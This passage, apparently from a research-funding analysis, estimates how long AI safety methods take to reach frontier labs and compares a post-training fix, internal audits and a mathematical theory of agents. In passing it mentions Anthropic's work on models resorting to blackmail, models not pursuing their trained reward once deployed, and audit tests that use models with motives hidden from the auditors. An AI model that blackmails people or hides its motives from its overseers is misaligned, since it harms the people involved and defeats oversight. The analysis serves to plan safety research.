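A related theorem in *General agents contain world models* (2025) shows that an agent able to achieve long sequences of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, even if the agent often fails. The model's largest possible error shrinks with the square root of the sequence's length, so a sequence four times as long halves that error.

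The treatment example works only because the researchers know what the agent wants. An agent that switches late might think treatment A is weak, or it might care about side effects. Without further assumptions, nobody can recover both the goal and the beliefs from behavior alone. A theory of how goals form is even further off. Levine points out that a model trained to earn a reward often doesn't pursue that reward once people use it. He says a theory that could predict a model's motivations from its training would be an important advance.

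No frontier lab is known to use such a theory. The closest measure in Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1 is a score for "causal decision-theory adherence," which measures whether a model considers only the direct effects of its actions. This score describes how a model reasons, but it can't be used to predict which goals the model will have.

| Years (illustration) | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
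|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | 3 | 12 | 24 | Middle figures for these two stages add up to the 20 years that some undirected research took in Project Hindsight; the rest is judgment |
| Working method | 2 | 8 | 12 | See above |
| Testing | 1 | 2 | 5 | Judgment |
| Decision to adopt | 4 | 6 | 12 | Evidence from medicine |
| Spread | 0 | 1 | 10 | Evidence from medicine |
| **Starting total** | 10 | 29 | 63 | |
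| **After allowing for few companies** | 6.1 | 22.5 | 43 | Judgment |
| **After allowing for changing models** | 6.1 | 22.5 | 44 | Judgment: adds a year in the high case only |
| **After allowing for AI researchers** | 4.1 | 14.5 | 29.5 | Judgment |

AI makes the idea stage 1.5 times as fast and the method and rebuilding stages twice as fast, but doesn't change the speed of testing. The small number of companies and their fast releases help this project least, because most of its time is spent finding the right concepts.

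### Starting from defense instead

The first adjustment removes approval time, which makes up little of the defense lag. In the middle estimate for the post-training method, this adjustment shortens the medical lag by six and a half years, but it might not shorten the defense lag at all. The table gives the direction of each adjustment from either starting point.

| Difference | Stage affected | Relative to medicine | Relative to defense | Strength of evidence |
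|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few companies decide what to adopt | Decision and spread | Shorter, often by years | Little change; longer for some outside projects | Moderate: several adoptions have dates, but refusals are mostly hidden |
| Models keep changing | Working method and testing, which researchers may have to repeat | Longer, by up to a year for each new model that breaks the method | Slightly longer or no change | Good that it happens, weak on how often |
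| AI does part of the research | Idea, working method and testing | Shorter | Shorter by the same factors | Good for measured failures with short experiments, weak elsewhere |
| A late result may be worthless | Mainly testing and decision, through urgency | Slightly shorter, but each year of lag costs more | Shorter, possibly by years, and each year of lag may cost more | Weak: the size depends on the project and the deadline |

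The project tables leave out any saving from urgency, to avoid counting a lab's speed twice.

### The chance of finishing in time

The next table applies the formula for comparing an average lag with an average deadline. Each cell gives the low, middle and high case.

| Project (illustration) | Lag | Deadline 3 years away on average | Deadline 15 years away on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training method | 2, 9 or 34 months | 95%, 80% or 51% | 99%, 95% or 84% |
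| Internal audit | 8, 32 or 96 months | 82%, 53% or 27% | 96%, 85% or 65% |
| Mathematical theory | 4.1, 14.5 or 29.5 years | 42%, 17% or 9% | 79%, 51% or 34% |

The formula overstates the chances of long projects. Multiplying separate chances for each stage lowers the middle results for the three-year deadline to 79 percent for the post-training method, 45 percent for the audit and 6 percent for the theory.

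If the theory had a one-in-ten chance of ever producing something a lab could use, its 17 percent would fall below 2 percent.

The funder can find the most important input by starting from the middle case and changing one number at a time. Every column of the table except the last uses the three-year deadline.

| Project (illustration) | Stage that matters most | Chance with that stage at its high and low values | Chance without AI speed-ups | Chance if the deadline moves from 3 to 15 years |
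|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training method | The lab's decision and release | 57% to 90% | 68% | 80% to 95% |
| Internal audit | Testing | 39% to 61% | 40% | 53% to 85% |
| Mathematical theory | Idea | 12% to 26% | 12% | 17% to 51% |

The lab's willingness to use the post-training method matters more than the deadline, so the funder should find out early whether a lab wants it. For the other two kinds of research, the deadline matters more than any single stage. The funder can do little about the deadline, but can pay for better ways to check an internal audit, such as models with motives hidden from the auditors.

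### Whether to fund the mathematics anyway

On the middle estimates, to be as good an investment as the post-training method, the theory would have to be worth about 4.6 times as much if the deadline is three years away, but only 1.9 times as much if it is 15 years away. This comparison leaves out cost and the chance of failure. A theory that applied to every future model could easily be worth more than twice as much as a fix for one bad habit, so a funder who expects a late deadline has a good reason to pay for it.

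Parts of a theory can also be useful before the rest is finished. The result about goals and beliefs already implies that behavioral tests can't determine a model's goals without further assumptions, which is a reason to fund internal audits now. Mathematical results remain valid when a lab releases a new model, and most of this work needs no expensive computing.

AI might shorten the wait more than the estimate assumes. Levine describes an automated system that writes machine-checked proofs about when two programs that can read each other's code will cooperate. If AI sped up the idea stage by a factor of 10 instead of 1.5, the middle lag would fall from 14.5 to 7.7 years, and the chance of meeting the 15-year deadline would rise from 51 to 66 percent. But agents have not yet shown that they are good at finding concepts, which this speedup would require.

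One argument against the mathematical study of agents is that it has had a public research agenda for almost 12 years without any known adoption. Eliezer Yudkowsky, once its most prominent advocate, has said that too little time remains for it to have much effect. Researchers who could work on measured failures instead may achieve more by doing so.

The existing theorems also don't closely describe real models. The theorem about treatments assumes that researchers know the agent's goal, can question the agent as often as they like, and can see its exact probability of choosing each action. It also covers only decisions that don't change the conditions they depend on, while an AI agent's actions change what it faces next. Classical theories of rational choice assume unlimited computing power. A theory could be correct and still describe no system that a lab will build. Some of this theoretical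 work might also help labs build better planners, which would bring the deadline closer.

These objections count most against funding a complete theory in the hope of using it within three years, and less against small grants for definitions, impossibility results and precisely stated problems. One of Levine's open problems is to find how many experiments researchers would need to recover an agent's beliefs if each experiment showed only a single choice. An answer would bring the theorem closer to a usable test, and an AI agent could take over the problem as currently stated.

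### Errors that spoil an estimate

The low estimate for the post-training method probably counts some of the time saved by AI twice. It relies on Anthropic's 2025 work on blackmail, when the company was already using Claude to write training data, and then divides the research time by a further speed-up for AI. This mistake is easy to make when a figure comes from a recent project. Signs of it are the same cause appearing in two rows, or a total shorter than the experiments alone would take.

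A lag of zero or less usually means that someone measured it from publication. For example, Anthropic used an auditing method on Claude Opus 4.6 and released the model about three months before publishing the method, so the lag measured from publication is minus three months.

If the end date comes from one company's system card, the estimate measures only that company's adoption. Anthropic's use of internal auditing, for example, is weak evidence of when every frontier lab will use it. If the last lab adopts the method two years after the first, the audit's middle lag rises from 32 to 56 months, and its chance of meeting the three-year deadline falls from 53 to 39 percent.

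A reference class leaves out failed methods if every case in it has an end date. A funder who looked only at the newer auditing tool, for example, would overlook the sparse autoencoders that didn't reliably help in the same test. Funders can correct for this by including methods that weren't adopted and allowing for the chance that the project fails.

Applying a single speed-up to the whole lag is almost always wrong. For the post-training method, dividing the full 17 months by five gives about three and a half months and a 91 percent chance of meeting the three-year deadline. Applying the speed-ups only to the research gives nine months and an 80 percent chance.
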